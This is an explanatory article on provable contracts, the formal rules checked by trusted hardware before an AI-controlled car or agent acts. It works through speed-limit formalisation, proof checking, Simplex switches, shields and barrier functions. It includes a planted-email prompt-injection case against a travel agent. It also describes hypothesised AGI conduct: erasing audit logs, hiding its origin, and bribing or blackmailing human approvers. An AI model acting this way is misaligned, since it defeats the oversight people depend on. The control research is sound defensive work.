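# Provable contracts for AI-controlled cars, power grids and logistics: how operating constraints are written, enforced and checked

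## What is a provable contract?

A provable contract is a rule in a formal language, such as logic or mathematics, that a trusted device checks before it lets a machine act. For example, if the AI driving a car requests more speed from the motor than the law allows, the request first goes to a small device that works out whether the car would exceed the limit. Since it would, the device does not pass the request on to the motor. An ordinary speed limit, by contrast, does not prevent a driver from speeding, and any fine comes afterwards.

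The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed provable contracts, under that name, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their aim was much broader than making cars obey traffic law. In their subtitle, they call provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the mental range of a human being. Their examples are drones, robots, DNA synthesizers, the graphics processors (GPUs) on which AI runs, and a plane that will not fly into buildings. The car example comes from a blog post by Connor Watts, also titled *Provably Safe Systems* (2024), which summarized the paper. Watts imagined a contract under which a self-driving car can never exceed the speed limit or run a red light, and mentioned power grids and logistics networks as other places to use such contracts.

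A speed limit is a good test of provable contracts because it is a simple case compared with AGI. If the method cannot handle a speed limit, it is hard to see how it could handle the bioterrorism scenario that Tegmark and Omohundro discuss.

### The parts of the machine and the parts of the proof

These machines run in a loop in which sensors take measurements, a controller uses them to decide what to do, and actuators carry out the decision. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists valves, breakers, switches and motors as examples of actuators. In a car, the controller is the driving program, often a neural network whose workings nobody can read like ordinary code, and the actuators are the motor, brakes and steering. The device that enforces the contract sits between the controller and the actuators.

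A specification states exactly what the machine must or must not do. Here, the specification is that the car's speed never exceeds the limit. A world model is a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, used to calculate what a command would lead to. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, adds a verifier, which produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

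That last qualification matters, as an example with made-up numbers shows. A car is travelling at 48 km/h where the limit is 50, and the controller commands enough force from the motor to accelerate at 1 m/s² on a flat road for half a second. That adds 0.5 m/s, or 1.8 km/h, bringing the car to 49.8 km/h. If the world model allows for the motor overshooting its commands by up to 10 percent, the worst case is 49.98 km/h, just under the limit. Now suppose the model treats the road as flat, but it actually slopes downhill at 5 percent. Gravity adds nearly 0.9 km/h in that half second, and the car breaks the limit even though every step of the proof was correct. The flat road was an assumption, which is a condition that the proof takes for granted and that must be true for the guarantee to hold.

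*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between what is proved and what is assumed, but for software agents. Lean, a language and proof checker for formal mathematics, confirms that the paper's conclusions follow from its definitions. Whether the conclusions hold for a deployed system depends on assumptions that the paper states separately and Lean does not check.

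### Tegmark and Omohundro's definitions

The broadest term is *provably compliant system*, which covers any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. *Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will meet the specification. *Provably compliant hardware* is the physical counterpart, such as a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key, or a GPU that runs only proof-carrying code. A *provable contract* governs physical actions by having secure hardware check that each action complies with the specification before it happens. A *provable meta-contract* constrains how people may create or change other contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure. If a city lowers a speed limit from 50 to 30, a meta-contract would determine who may change the limit in the car's contract.

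In the paper's running text, a contract uses secure hardware, but in its table of definitions, a contract is the secure hardware. The difference matters because either the rule or the device that enforces it can be faulty while the other works correctly. It is clearer to use "contract" only for the rule and to treat the device as what enforces it.

### One action from proposal to execution

Omohundro summarizes the procedure in *Regulating AGI* (2025). The AI proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action meets the contract. A program checks the proof, and the action goes ahead if and only if the proof holds.

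The most detailed version so far concerns software agents that book travel and make payments. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, put the agent inside a program they call the Airlock, which is its only channel to the outside. When the agent requests an action $a$ in a state $s$, the Airlock writes down what the agent has to prove. In simplified notation:

$$\forall s' \; \big( D(a,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s') \big)$$

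Here $C$ is the contract's condition and $D$ is the model of what the action can do. Every state $s'$ that the model allows, during the action or at its end, must satisfy the condition. For the car, $C$ would be "speed at most 50" and $D$ would be the sum above with its 10 percent margin. (The agent may not see the whole state, in which case its proof has to cover every state it cannot rule out.)

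The Airlock itself forms the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. The agent must also prove that the model covers the action. Otherwise, an action with no modelled outcomes would pass automatically, because any claim is true of every member of an empty set.

In one worked example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. A planted email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the agent tries. There is no valid proof that this action complies with the contract, so the Airlock blocks it without having to detect that the email was a trick.

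The last step is more complicated for a car. The Airlock can reject a booking and do nothing more, but a car travelling at 50 km/h needs a fallback, a simple and trusted action such as easing off or braking. Ciliberto and colleagues include a counterpart to this fallback, a control routine that runs between the agent's requests and can correct or end the task. Because conditions change while the agent looks for a proof, they also require each proof to remain valid for a stated number of control steps, after which it expires. They have proved their guarantees in Lean, but they leave evaluating the scheme's practical performance and overhead to later work.

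*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a related design that adds a check, after the action, that the result meets the rules. For a car, that check would come too late to prevent a violation, but it might reveal that the world model was wrong.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof by confirming each step, but to find one it has to search through possible strings, whose number grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, which has a checker of only 300 lines of Python that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They also explain that splitting a proof into parts makes it easier to find, because two searches through $2^n$ candidates take far less computation than one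 search through $2^{2n}$. With $n = 20$, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, found that checking a safety proof took far less time than producing one. On mid-1990s hardware, their prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof for a small program. Their checker, about five pages of C, confirmed such proofs in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds.

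This asymmetry makes it reasonable to leave the proving to an untrusted AI. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. A more capable AI will find more proofs, but a sound checker will still reject false ones. As Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, no general procedure settles every statement of this kind, and an agent may fail to find an existing proof in time, so the checker blocks an action that would have been fine. That is a nuisance when booking a hotel, but it could be worse on a road, where a burst of speed may occasionally get a car out of trouble.

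Hardly any of this machinery is necessary for the speed limit itself, because the device can do the arithmetic. Ciliberto and colleagues contrast their Airlock with a policy engine, a program that decides whether to allow an action and can therefore enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot. Their example of a harder rule is that a car must not crash. A crash is easy to name as a forbidden state, but it is much harder to identify every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to one. "Do not exceed 50" is simple enough to decide on the spot, so it makes sense to prove that the device's arithmetic never lets a bad command through. Engineers can prove this once, before the car is sold, instead of proving each command safe.

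### Where the idea comes from

Necula and Lee were working on operating systems. The kernel, the core of such a system, sometimes has to run a small program from an outside source, say a filter that picks out certain network packets, at full speed and with direct access to memory. A malicious or merely sloppy program could do a lot of damage there. Existing safeguards mostly worked by checking the program as it ran, which cost time. Necula and Lee had the kernel publish a safety policy and required the supplier to attach a proof that the program obeys it. After a single check the program could run unsupervised, and their filters ran about ten times faster than the standard interpreted ones. Tampering gains an attacker nothing: either the altered program no longer matches its proof, or it still provably obeys the policy and the alteration is harmless. (Tegmark and Omohundro date proof-carrying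 code to Necula's thesis of 1998, but the paper with Lee is two years older.)

The policy in those experiments specified which memory addresses a program may read and write. The world model was a simplified description of one processor, the DEC Alpha, and left out details irrelevant to the task, such as timing and caches. Processors are among the easiest objects to model because, unlike roads, they are designed to follow a manual.

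The other precursor of provable contracts is the smart contract. Nick Szabo introduced the term in the 1990s for agreements that hardware or software would enforce in place of the law, and he considered the vending machine a primitive example. In another of his examples, a bank gains control of a car's digital keys if the buyer stops paying off the loan. Szabo noted that this shouldn't happen while the car is doing 75 mph on the freeway, which is another instance of the fallback problem.

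Smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain are programs that carry out cryptocurrency transactions. Omohundro sees provable contracts as a generalization of them. Programmers must specify what a smart contract will do in every situation, whereas a provable contract states only the conditions that must hold and leaves the choice of action to the AI.

### Contracts or lawsuits

Omohundro's essay mainly argues against relying on liability law to control powerful AI. Liability makes companies careful because victims can sue them, but this works only if someone can establish which system did the harm and who is behind it. Omohundro expects AGI to prevent this, since it could break into computers and erase the audit records, hide where it came from, and act strategically. Freely available models make the problem worse. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone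 can retrain one on a home computer. Omohundro also has little faith in human approval of each action, because people are too slow and an AI could bribe or blackmail them. His slogan, "Humans-Define-the-Loop", means that people write the rules in advance and devices apply them.

Hidden origins are a minor worry for cars, which have number plates and manufacturers. A simpler argument from Ciliberto and colleagues fits cars better: compensation cannot undo every harm, and a legal duty does not by itself give an AI agent any reason to care about breaking it. The car's maker does have a reason to care, so liability is still useful, and Omohundro holds that provable contracts will have to be integrated with the legal system. His point about break-ins also applies to the enforcing device. An intruder who can erase a log may be able to reach that device too, which is why the definition requires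 *secure* hardware.

### What "hard-coded" can mean

Watts calls the terms of a provable contract "hard-coded constraints". People could use that phrase of several rather different cars.

One way to limit a car's speed is to write the maximum as a fixed number in the driving software. This protection is weak because another part of the program may bypass the number, a bug may overwrite it, or an update may change it. If a neural network does the driving, there may be no line of code where the number would take effect.

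In another car, a separate device stores the number and sits between the driving software and the motor. The driving software's behavior no longer matters, as long as the software has no other route to the motor. But the device can have faults of its own, and it may work for years without anyone proving anything about it.

For another car, someone has proved that no sequence of commands can take it over the limit. Without the device, this proof is worth little, because it covers only one program and somebody could load a different one. A provable contract in the full sense needs both the proof and the device.

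A proof that a car cannot speed is about a model of the car, and it applies to the car on the road only as far as the motor, the brakes and the slope under the wheels match that model. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore go too far when they write that breaking a contract would be "provably physically impossible", as does Watts in calling mathematics infallible. Tegmark and Omohundro are aware of the gap. Their list of open problems includes a framework for provably compliant hardware, which would have to bound the error in treating a physical system as a computation, and another for provably valid sensors.

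## How is a speed limit written so that a machine can check it?

The simplest version of the rule is that the car's speed is at most the limit at all times. In symbols:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(v \le L)$$

Here $v$ is the speed and $L$ is the limit. $\mathbf{G}$, for "globally", means that the condition in brackets holds now and at every later moment. Without it, the formula would cover only a single moment. $\mathbf{G}$ comes from temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time.

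Temporal logic keeps the symbols of ordinary logic: $\neg$ for "not", $\wedge$ for "and", $\vee$ for "or" and $\Rightarrow$ for "if ... then". It adds $\mathbf{F}$, "at some moment from now on", and, in some versions, $\mathbf{O}$ ("once"), "at some moment up to now". A variant called metric temporal logic also attaches time intervals to these letters. With an interval in seconds, one can write a more lenient speed rule:

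$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(v > L \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,(v \le L)\big)$$

Whenever the car is over the limit, it must be back under it within three seconds. This rule is weak because the car could speed for three seconds, dip below the limit for an instant and speed again, indefinitely. Without the three-second limit, the rule would be even weaker, because a car that had been speeding for an hour would not yet have broken it and could still slow down later.

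### From one number to many

A real limit depends on where the car is, the time of day, the type of vehicle and sometimes the weather, so $L$ has to become a function:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(v \le L(\text{place}, \text{time}, \text{vehicle}, \text{weather})\big)$$

Often several speed limits apply at once, and the lowest one counts. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) expresses the speed rule for German motorways as four conditions joined by $\wedge$ ("and"). The car must keep to its lane's limit, keep to the maximum for its vehicle type (80 km/h for a truck), be able to stop within the distance it can see, and be slow enough to reach an upcoming lower limit without braking abruptly. Many stretches of motorway have no posted limit, but the car's field of view still limits its speed there. In the paper's tests, a field of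 view of 200 meters gave a maximum of 180 km/h.

The true speed $v$ is not available to any device, which has only a measurement $m$. If the measurement can be off by at most $\varepsilon$, a device that must guarantee $v \le L$ has to enforce

$$m \le L - \varepsilon$$

Showing that the car was speeding requires $m > L + \varepsilon$ instead. With a limit of 50 km/h and an error of up to 1 km/h, the device has to keep the reading at or below 49 km/h, while an auditor can object only to readings above 51 km/h. Maierhofer and colleagues allow for measurement error when they define a standstill, but they compare the speed with the limit directly. A direct comparison is good enough for scoring recorded traffic, but an enforcing device would need the margin. The car's measured position also has an error, so the cautious choice is to apply the lowest limit in force anywhere the car might be.

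### What the law leaves open

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues split the task of formalising a traffic rule into two parts in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017). Codification turns the rule into a formula but leaves terms such as "overtaking" or "safe distance" as undefined labels. Concretisation defines those labels in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations. They found concretisation harder, and this is also true for speed limits.

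To check a speed limit, a machine needs an exact rule for where a new limit begins, which few drivers have ever needed. Maierhofer and colleagues divide the road into short pieces of lane, each with its own limit, and require the car to obey the lowest limit of any piece it touches. A lower limit therefore applies as soon as the front bumper crosses the boundary, and a higher one applies only after the rear bumper has left the slower piece.

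Some American school zones have a lower limit "when children are present". It is easy to codify:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\text{in zone} \wedge \text{children present}) \Rightarrow v \le L_{\text{school}}\big)$$

To write a speed limit that applies when children are nearby as a formula, someone must decide how close a child has to be, whether a child behind a fence or in a parked car counts, and what the car should do when it can't tell a short adult from a child. A police officer can settle such cases on the spot, but whoever writes the formula must settle them all in advance.

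The vaguest requirement is that drivers suit their speed to the conditions, as Rule 125 of the UK Highway Code advises. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) codifies it as the lowest of four thresholds, for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. This is easy to check, but Rule 125 contains no such numbers, so whoever writes the formula has to invent part of the rule. The German requirement that drivers be able to stop within the distance they can see has a firmer basis, because the permitted speed follows from that distance by physics, and fog shortens the distance. But the result also depends on how hard the car can brake. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed 10 m/s² in their tests, which requires a dry road and good tires.

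### Translating real traffic codes

Rizaldi and colleagues formalized the German traffic-law paragraph on overtaking in Isabelle, a proof-checking system comparable to Lean. They automatically generated the code that evaluates lanes and safe distances, and proved that it matched their definitions. The proofs don't fully cover the code as it ran, because they are about real numbers and the computer used rounded ones. They considered rounded numbers sufficient for a numerical example.

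That example was a single simulated drive, in which a car controlled by an existing planning program overtook a slower one. The car obeyed every rule except the one about merging back. German law requires the overtaking driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible", which the formula expressed as merging exactly when there was enough room, and the car merged too late. When the researchers weakened the rule to "merge only if there is enough room", the car passed. But a car that stayed in the fast lane forever would also pass, so the weakened rule no longer requires the car to return "as soon as possible". A proof checker would not have flagged the change, because both formulas are well-formed.

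The motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues draw on German traffic regulations, an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They wrote each rule both as a formula and in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it. They evaluated the formulas on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, mostly from drone footage of German motorways, each for several seconds. Only 78 percent kept the speed rule, 63 percent kept a safe distance, and 37 percent obeyed every rule tested. This shows that a computer can evaluate the formulas on real traffic. The results are weaker evidence that the formulas match the law, because nobody had a court's verdict on each vehicle to compare them with. The recordings also barely tested some rules. For example, every vehicle obeyed the ban on U-turns, but the recordings contain no situation that would have tested it.

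One of the motorway rules forbids a car from moving into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead is about to join from a ramp. The formula uses $\mathbf{F}$ because the other vehicle will be on the motorway at some later moment. Someone checking a recording can see whether the vehicle joined, but a device in a moving car must predict this before it acts. The basic speed limit needs no prediction of other drivers, which is a large part of why it suits a provable contract.

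Intersections are more complicated. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff covered stop signs, traffic lights and rights of way, and tested the rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. About 90 percent of the recorded vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. Some of the others rolled slowly through instead of standing still for three seconds, a parameter the researchers chose. The researchers left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trains and police officers' signals, and assumed that the car has a clear view. Those are big omissions for a city. For example, a car should break the coded rule when a police officer waves it through.

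All this takes experts a lot of time, and newer work uses language models to do the translation. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line, and had it write them in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. In their best method, the model worked out who must do what, then described the scene, including facts the law takes for granted, and then wrote the code. This method got 75 percent of the rules right, compared with 60 percent for direct translation. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so the score is a poor guide to what is possible now.

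Finding which rules apply is a separate task. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jian, Yu and colleagues split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained a small language model to match each provision to the road situations it covers. The model found about 95 percent of the correct matches, and about 76 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. Without the training, it found just as many correct matches, but only 19 percent of its proposals were correct. An unnecessary match may slow the car down without reason, while a missing one might let it drive through roadworks at the ordinary limit. Jian and colleagues have also field-tested a monitor in a car that uses this method to observe compliance in real time.

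Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a proof checker still won't catch a formula that misstates the law. It can only confirm that a car obeys the formula, so a person who can read both must check that they mean the same thing. This is easier for a speed limit because its formula takes only a minute to read.

### When rules conflict

Drivers sometimes have good reason to break a rule, and the law often makes room for this. In *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a simulation based on the UK Highway Code, vehicles can violate a rule and the program then considers mitigating circumstances before it applies a penalty. A provable contract has no such afterwards. If speeding is ever to be acceptable, the exception must be in the formula:

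$$\mathbf{G}\,(\neg\,\text{emergency} \Rightarrow v \le L)$$

If the speed limit has an exception for emergencies, someone has to decide when there is one. For an ambulance, a dispatcher could decide. For a private car about to be hit, the driving AI is the natural choice, but then it can lift its own limit whenever it reports an emergency.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, handle conflicts by ranking the rules. They developed the method for the self-driving cars of their employer, nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that assigns a number to every possible course of events. The number is zero if the car complies and larger for worse violations. For a speed limit, it could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. Rulebooks may leave some rules unranked, but if the rules are in a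 strict order, the car compares its options on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. No option is forbidden outright, because the car still has to choose one when all of them are bad.

Suppose a car is driving at the 50 km/h speed limit when a truck comes up behind it at 60 km/h and does not brake. The car can turn off the road in a few seconds. These numbers are invented. The collision score is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds at impact.

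| Option | Collision score | Speeding score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 50 and be struck | 10 | 0 |
| Speed up to 55 for 2 seconds, still be struck | 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Speed up to 60 for 4 seconds and turn off | 0 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Speed up to 70 for 4 seconds and turn off | 0 | 4 × 20 = 80 |

If avoiding collisions ranks above the speed limit, the car speeds up to 60. It does not go to 70, because 60 is enough to avoid the collision and 70 would break the limit by more. If the speed limit ranks first, the car stays at 50 and the truck hits it.

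Censi and colleagues also describe a rulebook that puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. In one experiment, this ranking made the car stay in its lane and hit a vehicle coming the wrong way, although swerving into another vehicle would have meant a slower impact. The truck driver would presumably be at fault for the rear-end collision. So if the speed limit ranks between the two kinds of collision, the car again stays at 50 and gets hit, without breaking the limit or being at fault.

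nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules at the time, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They held that public regulation, not engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. Researchers are still choosing their own. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) puts the speed limit at level 3 and collisions with vehicles at level 9, and counts speeding only beyond a set margin. *ScenicRules* (2026) includes a method that rearranges the priorities to fit human judgments of example drives. This may produce a car that people like, which is not quite the same as one that obeys the law.

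### Should the limit be absolute?

Besides the truck example, another reason to allow exceptions is that a car which never speeds may be a hazard among faster traffic. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, then the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving car project, told Reuters that for this reason its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 mph when the surrounding traffic did. The project later became Waymo, which has since presented its robotaxis as cars that obey posted limits. Tesla leaves more to the driver, who supervises its driver-assistance software and is responsible for the car's speed. In October 2025 the company added a profile called "Mad Max", with higher speeds than the existing "Hurry" profile. Drivers reported that it went well over posted limits, and the US road safety regulator contacted Tesla about it.

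On the other side, Maierhofer and colleagues point out that automated cars react faster than people and can therefore obey the rules strictly without necessarily disturbing the flow of traffic. A stronger argument for an absolute limit in a provable contract is that anyone can check it from the speed and the limit alone. To check that a car was right to speed up in front of the truck, you would have to know what the truck was about to do and what else the car could have done. The simplest contract in this field would then become a hard one, because its proof would depend on predictions of human behavior.

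A compromise is to allow a small, fixed excess for a short time, whatever the reason:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(v \le L + 10) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\big(v > L \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}\,(v \le L)\big)$$

This would have been enough to escape the truck, and a device can still check it with a speed reading and a clock. The rule would need another condition, such as a minimum wait between bursts, to stop the car from using its five seconds over and over. It also changes the promise to the public from "never exceed the limit" to "never exceed the limit by more than 10".

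### What each part needs from the others

Even an absolute limit rests on assumptions, which engineers record in an assume-guarantee contract. Such a contract pairs what a component needs with what it promises in return. (This is an older use of the word "contract", and it involves no enforcing device.) For a speed limiter, a simplified set might look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Promises |
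|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor | The tires grip the road | The reading is within 1 km/h of the true speed |
| Motor | The battery voltage is in its normal range | The force is at most 10 percent above the command |
| Limiter | Both promises above, and a slope of at most 5 percent | The true speed stays at or below the limit |

The promises of the sensor and the motor cover two of the limiter's assumptions, so the contract for the whole car doesn't need them. Under that contract, the car does not speed if the tires grip, the voltage is normal and the slope is no steeper than 5 percent. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, work out how to combine contracts in this way for control systems. By their definition, one contract can replace another if it assumes no more and promises no less. A manufacturer could therefore fit a sensor accurate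 to 0.5 km/h without redoing the proof for the limiter, provided the new sensor relies on no extra assumptions. For systems and contracts made up of linear equations and inequalities, a computer can check all this with standard optimization methods.

*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021), which proves the general theory correct in the proof assistant Coq, defines a contract as satisfied if the promise holds *or* the assumption fails. If a contract assumes that the tires grip, a car that slides down an icy hill at 70 in a 50 zone still satisfies it. The logic is sound, but it means that somebody has to monitor the assumptions as well as the speed, and decide what the car should do when an assumption fails.

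Contracts can also depend on each other. In *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2022) consider a fleet of vehicles and a central coordinator that gives each one a stretch of free road. Each vehicle's contract guarantees that it will stay within its stretch, assuming that it can do so at the start. The coordinator's contract guarantees that the next stretches will not overlap, assuming that the vehicles stayed within the last ones. The reasoning is not circular, because each guarantee relies only on what happened earlier. If the stretches do not overlap at the start, they never will, which makes this condition an invariant. The coordinator's map also includes a speed limit for every road, and traffic rules further constrain the stretches. The invariant holds only if every vehicle keeps its contract, and human drivers are not bound by one.

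## How can a machine stop an AI driver from exceeding the limit?

A device that caps the power to the motor can keep a car from accelerating past 50 km/h. This is not enough where a 50 km/h zone changes to a 30 km/h zone, because a car that enters the slower zone at 50 is speeding even with its motor off. The car has to start braking before the boundary, so the device must look ahead and be able to apply the brakes.

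### When the braking has to start

Suppose the car is travelling at speed $v$, a zone with the lower limit $L$ begins at distance $d$, and the brakes reduce the speed by $b$ every second. Slowing from $v$ to $L$ takes $(v-L)/b$ seconds. The average speed during that time is $(v+L)/2$, so the car covers a distance of $(v^2-L^2)/2b$. It can enter the zone legally only if that distance is no more than $d$, or

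$$v^2 - L^2 \le 2bd$$

A car slowing from 50 to 30 km/h (13.9 to 8.3 m/s) at 3 m/s², which is fairly firm braking, needs about 21 meters. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car first travels another 7 meters at 50 km/h. With gentler braking of 1.5 m/s², the braking alone takes about 41 meters.

The value of $b$ is an assumption about the car and the road. A 5 percent downhill slope reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², which increases the braking distance from 21 meters to nearly 25. Assuming weak brakes is cautious, but it often makes the car slow down sooner than it needs to.

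*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) states the condition more generally as $B(v) \le d + B(L)$, where $B(v)$ is the distance the car needs to stop from speed $v$. The braking no longer has to be constant, so an engineer could take $B$ from measurements. The condition must hold for every limit ahead, and a place where the car has to stop counts as a limit of zero. In the paper's example, the limit drops from 100 to 50 km/h after 40 meters, and the car brakes at 3.4 m/s². A car doing 60 km/h can slow down in time. A car doing 90 km/h can't, even though it is within the current limit, because it would need about 64 meters to slow to 50 km/h.

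The device also makes its decisions at intervals, and until the next one the AI may still be accelerating. If a control cycle lasts $\Delta$ seconds and the AI requests an acceleration of $a$, the device has to check that the car could still slow down in time *after* the cycle:

$$v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v+a\Delta)^2 - L^2}{2b} \le d$$

A car doing 45 km/h, with $b$ at 3 m/s², would need 14.5 meters to slow to the limit if it braked at once. If the AI requests an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², a device with a half-second cycle has to refuse it at any distance under 26.5 meters. With a cycle of a tenth of a second, that distance falls to about 17 meters, so a faster device can leave the AI more freedom. Railways have long used braking curves of this kind.

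A car can therefore be within every limit and already be certain to break one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) separates the states that the rule allows from the smaller set of safe states, from which some available command will keep the car within the rule from then on. Its example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. The device has to keep the car inside the smaller set, which makes that set an invariant. Three main designs do this.

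### Simplex: a switch and a trusted fallback

The Simplex architecture has an untrusted controller that does the driving, a simple trusted controller that can take over, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers safely on critical equipment.

At each cycle, the monitor predicts where the AI's command would take the car. If the braking condition would still hold there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the trusted controller brakes. When there is no formula for the safe states, the monitor can simulate the trusted controller braking from the predicted state and let the command through only if the simulated car slows down in time. If a later simulation fails, the car can still follow the last successful one.

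One such system is in service on fighter jets, where the untrusted controller is a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the plane dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up. Because the system has only this one maneuver, its designers could check it thoroughly, and pilots know what to expect.

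The weakness of a switch is that it is abrupt. If the AI holds 50 until the last moment, the monitor in the example above brakes at the full 3 m/s² between 21 and 28 meters from the zone. After half a second of braking, the car may have a little room to spare, so the monitor returns control to the AI, which stops braking, and the monitor takes over again. Engineers can prevent this repeated switching by keeping the fallback in charge until a further condition is met, such as the car reaching 30. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that the monitor must also switch early enough to allow for delays in sensing and in the switch itself.

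### Shields: a list of allowed actions

A shield defines the set of actions that the AI may take in each situation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a function $\nabla: S \to 2^A$ from states to sets of actions. If the AI chooses an action in the set, the shield does not intervene. Otherwise, the AI has to take an action from the set.

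For the car doing 45 km/h with a half-second cycle, and with only three possible actions, the shield would look like this:

| Distance to the 30 zone | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 26.5 m | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 20.7 to 26.5 m | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| 14.5 to 20.7 m | blocked | blocked | allowed |

Below 14.5 meters, no action would be good enough, but a car whose shield has been on from the start never gets below that distance at that speed.

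Engineers calculate the table in advance from a model of the car and its surroundings. This works well when there are few possible situations. With 100 speeds and 100 distances, there are 10,000. Adding ten other vehicles, each with its own speed and distance, raises the number to $10^{44}$, which is too many to list.

Some shields are weaker than a provable contract because they limit the chance of a violation instead of ruling it out. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. In one demonstration, an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava, with thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent. Such thresholds suit tasks where an action's outcome is partly random, but a shield that allows a 0.1 percent risk of speeding would not guarantee that the car always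 stays within the limit, $\mathbf{G}\,(v \le L)$.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) distinguishes adding a shield to a finished controller from using one while the controller is still learning. The difference may matter a good deal for a car, because an AI that learned to drive without a speed limiter might start to overtake expecting to reach 60, and then be held at 50 in the oncoming lane. Training with the limiter would have given it the chance to learn not to begin overtaking in that situation.

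### Control barrier functions: the nearest safe command

A control barrier function $h$ measures how much room the car has left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The rule is that $h$ may shrink only at a rate in proportion to its size:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and the constant $\alpha$ determines how fast the car may approach the edge. At the edge itself, $h$ is zero and may not shrink at all, so the car stays inside. At every cycle, the filter looks for the command closest to the AI's that satisfies this inequality:

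$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{AI}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

For the speed limit where the car is now, $h = L - v$, so the inequality becomes $a \le \alpha(L-v)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second and a limit of 50 km/h, the AI may accelerate at up to 1.4 m/s² at 40 km/h, at less than 0.3 m/s² at 48 km/h, and not at all at 50 km/h. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter more cautious, as *Mixed Traffic* (2025) notes of its own speed-limit barriers, because the car starts to adjust well before it reaches the limit.

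For a lower limit ahead, the braking condition supplies the barrier: $h = 2bd + L^2 - v^2$. Working out $\dot h$ gives

$$a \le -b + \frac{\alpha\,(2bd + L^2 - v^2)}{2v}$$

The filter then applies the smaller of the acceleration the AI requests and this bound. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 per second, $b$ is 3 m/s² and the car is approaching the 30 zone at 50 km/h. At 40 meters from the zone, the bound is positive, so the car need not brake. The bound reaches zero at about 34 meters, and if the car is still doing 50 at 30 meters, it has to brake at about 1 m/s². The barrier filter therefore starts braking earlier than the Simplex switch, but gently. With $\alpha$ at 2, it would start at about 28 meters.

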